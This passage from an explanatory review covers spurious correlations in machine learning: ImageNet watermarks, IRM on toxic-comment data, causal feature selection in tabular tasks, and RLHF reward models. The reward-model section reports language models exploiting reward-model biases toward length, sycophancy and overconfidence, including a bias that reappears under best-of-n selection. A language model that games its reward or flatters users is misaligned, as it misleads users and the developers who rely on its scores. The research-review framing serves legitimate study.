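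The researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark affected every model they tested, lowering accuracy by an average of 10.7 points. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current systems. But the example shows how long an unrecorded attribute can go unnoticed in a data set that thousands of researchers have used.

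When Li and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on images with altered textures, it relied less on texture but slightly more on the watermark. Adding the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points, compared with 30 before retraining.

### Toxic comments and comment length

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tested IRM on real text with one controlled attribute. They used Civil Comments, a collection of online news comments that annotators labelled for toxicity. About 450,000 of the comments are also labelled for the identity groups they mention. They sampled the data so that mention of a given group matched the toxic label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain, the same proportions as in Coloured MNIST.

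The models were logistic regressions on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning). The table gives their average accuracy over ten runs.

| Identity mentioned | Ordinary training, training domains | IRM, training domains | Ordinary training, test domain | IRM, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
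| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM did better in the test domain for three of the four groups. Its predictions also came closer to equalised odds, and the average gap in error rates for comments about Black people fell from 49.6% to 29.8%. But guessing would score 50%, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model unaffected by the identity correlation could reach 80%. They also tuned both methods partly on the test domain.

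In a further test, each model received an explicit indicator of whether the comment mentioned the group. Test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training and by 2 to 6 points with IRM, so IRM was less sensitive to the identity correlation.

To find out what IRM used instead, Adragna and colleagues represented each comment in two ways, as the sum of its word embeddings and as their mean. The sum tends to be larger for longer comments, while the mean removes that information. IRM scored 62.3% in the test domain with the sum, but only 50.0% in both the training and test domains with the mean. They conclude that the invariant feature was probably comment length, which predicts toxicity but does not cause it. The model would probably do worse on a platform that limits length, such as Twitter.

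The evidence for length is only suggestive. A mean still contains information about which words appear, and insults should help to predict toxicity. Test-domain accuracy of exactly 50.0% in all ten runs therefore looks more like the constant predictor that a strong penalty can produce. Taking the mean also makes the text features much smaller relative to the identity indicator, which was present in this test. That alone could explain why accuracy under ordinary training fell to 12.0%, close to the 10% expected from the identity alone. A clearer test would keep the mean and add the word count as a separate feature.

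If the feature was length, it played the same role as the equally reliable marker in the pneumonia example. The researchers had varied only the identity correlation, so nothing in the training data showed that length was spurious.

### Causal features in tabular data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied naturally occurring shifts without altering them. They collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several natural domains. In a diabetes task, for example, the domains are groups of people who identify with different races.

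For each task, they consulted existing research and sorted the columns by their relation to the target:

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes, these include education and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal:** all of the above, plus features that may affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it, such as obesity.
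- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, as diabetes affects the risk of hypertension.

They then trained about 42,000 models, choosing settings using only data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models with every available feature had the best accuracy in both the training and test domains, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models restricted to the causal features often did little more than predict the most common label.

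The drop in accuracy on moving to a new domain was also no smaller with causal features, except in one task. Using all features gave a significantly smaller drop in seven tasks. The exception was a task on hospital deaths, where the model using causal features always predicted the majority label, making it a constant predictor that was stable but uninformative.

In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and risk extrapolation were tested on the eight tasks with enough training domains and never outperformed ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction, the statistical method of Peters and colleagues, on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one.

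The researchers also checked whether misclassified features could explain the results, by removing features one at a time and by testing 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset beat the full set. The exception was a task on whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception does not favour causal predictors either.

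#### What the result says about invariance

Nastl and Hardt present their study as a challenge to the assumptions of causal theory, not to its logic. Their causal columns are not $X_c$ as the theory defines it, because the data omit many causes of diabetes or income. The circle example in an earlier section showed that a predictor that uses only some of the causes can have unequal risk even without a spurious attribute.

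In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the target across domains, while many non-causal features had a stable one. They argue that either the labels are wrong or unrecorded common causes distort the relations. They also argue that a model with all features does better because it can use the stable ones.

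The simulation generates a target from one "causal" feature and several "non-causal" ones. The full model performs better if the relation between the target and the non-causal features stays the same in the test data, and worse if it reverses. Because the equation for the target includes both kinds of feature, the simulation demonstrates the effect of a reversal rather than of causal direction.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation, which is that the best classifier in one domain is also best in any domain that merely reweights the same cases. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label exactly. It fails in Coloured MNIST, whose test domain also reweights the training data, but with weights that depend on colour and label together.

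### When a benchmark can reveal a shortcut

The size of the shift determines whether a benchmark can detect reliance on a spurious attribute. Machlanski and colleagues cite 2024 work by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo on a condition called spurious correlation reversal. If a predictor that uses a spurious feature starts with an advantage, a small shift will not remove that advantage.

In Coloured MNIST, a model that follows colour beats an ideal shape model in any test domain where colour matches more than 75% of labels. If colour matched 80% and 90% of labels in the two training domains and 78% in the test domain, the benchmark would contain a shift, but the model using the colour shortcut would still score higher.

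In such a benchmark, relying more on colour raises accuracy in both training and testing, so the models that do best in training also do best in the test domain. Nastl and Hardt found this pattern when they compared feature sets. Their tasks therefore cannot show whether models that use all the features would stay accurate if a shortcut's correlation with the label reversed. The natural shifts in these data were too mild, or affected the wrong features, for selecting causal features to improve accuracy. A developer whose next domain differs in similar ways has good reason to use all the features.

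### Reward models for language models

Some recent work applies independence penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on human choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people tend to prefer longer answers, for example, the reward model can learn to reward length itself.

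In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) name four such biases: length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user), reliance on irrelevant concepts, and discrimination. Their method adds an MMD penalty to the reward model's training so that its scores do not depend on features such as length or sycophancy. As with the earlier MMD penalties, the developer must first identify the feature.

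Other methods depend less on a recorded attribute. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the representation into causal and non-causal parts and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict the reward from the non-causal part, and gradient reversal, the technique from domain-adversarial training, discourages that part from containing information that would help the prediction. The method improved results on mathematical and dialogue tasks, and the paper also analyses length bias and sycophancy.

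*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, instead adds pairs of answers that separate length from content to the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses another language model to identify which qualities should matter. An error by that model could lead training to protect a spurious attribute or remove a causal one, much as the wrong birds did in Alavi's experiment.

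#### What happens to biases that nobody penalised

*Reward Bias Substitution* measured several biases at once and found a result similar to the one on UrbanCars. Penalising length during reinforcement learning shortened the language model's answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less factually accurate. If only length had been measured, the penalty would have appeared successful. The penalty applied directly to long answers and was not an independence constraint on the reward model, so the result does not establish that an MMD penalty would have the same effect.

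The same work tested a published correction that removes the correlation between length and reward on a fixed set of answers. The length bias returned for three of four reward models when the system generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. To see how this can happen, suppose every short answer scores 0 and each long answer scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. Length and reward are uncorrelated, but a system that picks the best of two short and two long answers will pick a long one 75% of the time.

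An MMD penalty with a Gaussian kernel would detect this difference because it compares whole distributions rather than averages. The larger difficulty would remain, because training a language model against a reward model changes the answers the reward model has to score. Each round of training in effect creates a new domain, and the language model moves towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

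Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found two less familiar biases, towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a certain position.

### Agreement and conflict with the controlled experiments

The field results agree with the controlled experiments where the spurious link reverses. Ordinary training did badly on the toxicity data for the same reason as on Coloured MNIST. IRM helped in both cases, but by at most 10 points on the real text, compared with about 50 on the coloured digits.

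The tabular results conflict with the large gains that Kaur and colleagues reported, partly because the shifts differed. The controlled experiments deliberately weakened or reversed a strong correlation, while Nastl and Hardt used the differences that already existed between their domains. Model selection probably matters too, as it did for IRM and V-REx on Coloured MNIST. Kaur and colleagues used test-domain data to choose settings, as did Adragna and colleagues, but Nastl and Hardt did not.

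The tabular study did not test penalties on recorded attributes, so the conflict does not extend to them. Nastl and Hardt included MMD, CORAL and domain-adversarial networks, but these methods compare domains rather than attribute values, and the main results group them with ordinary models. Makar and colleagues' finding that a penalty can improve accuracy even without a shortcut therefore remains untested on natural shifts of this kind.
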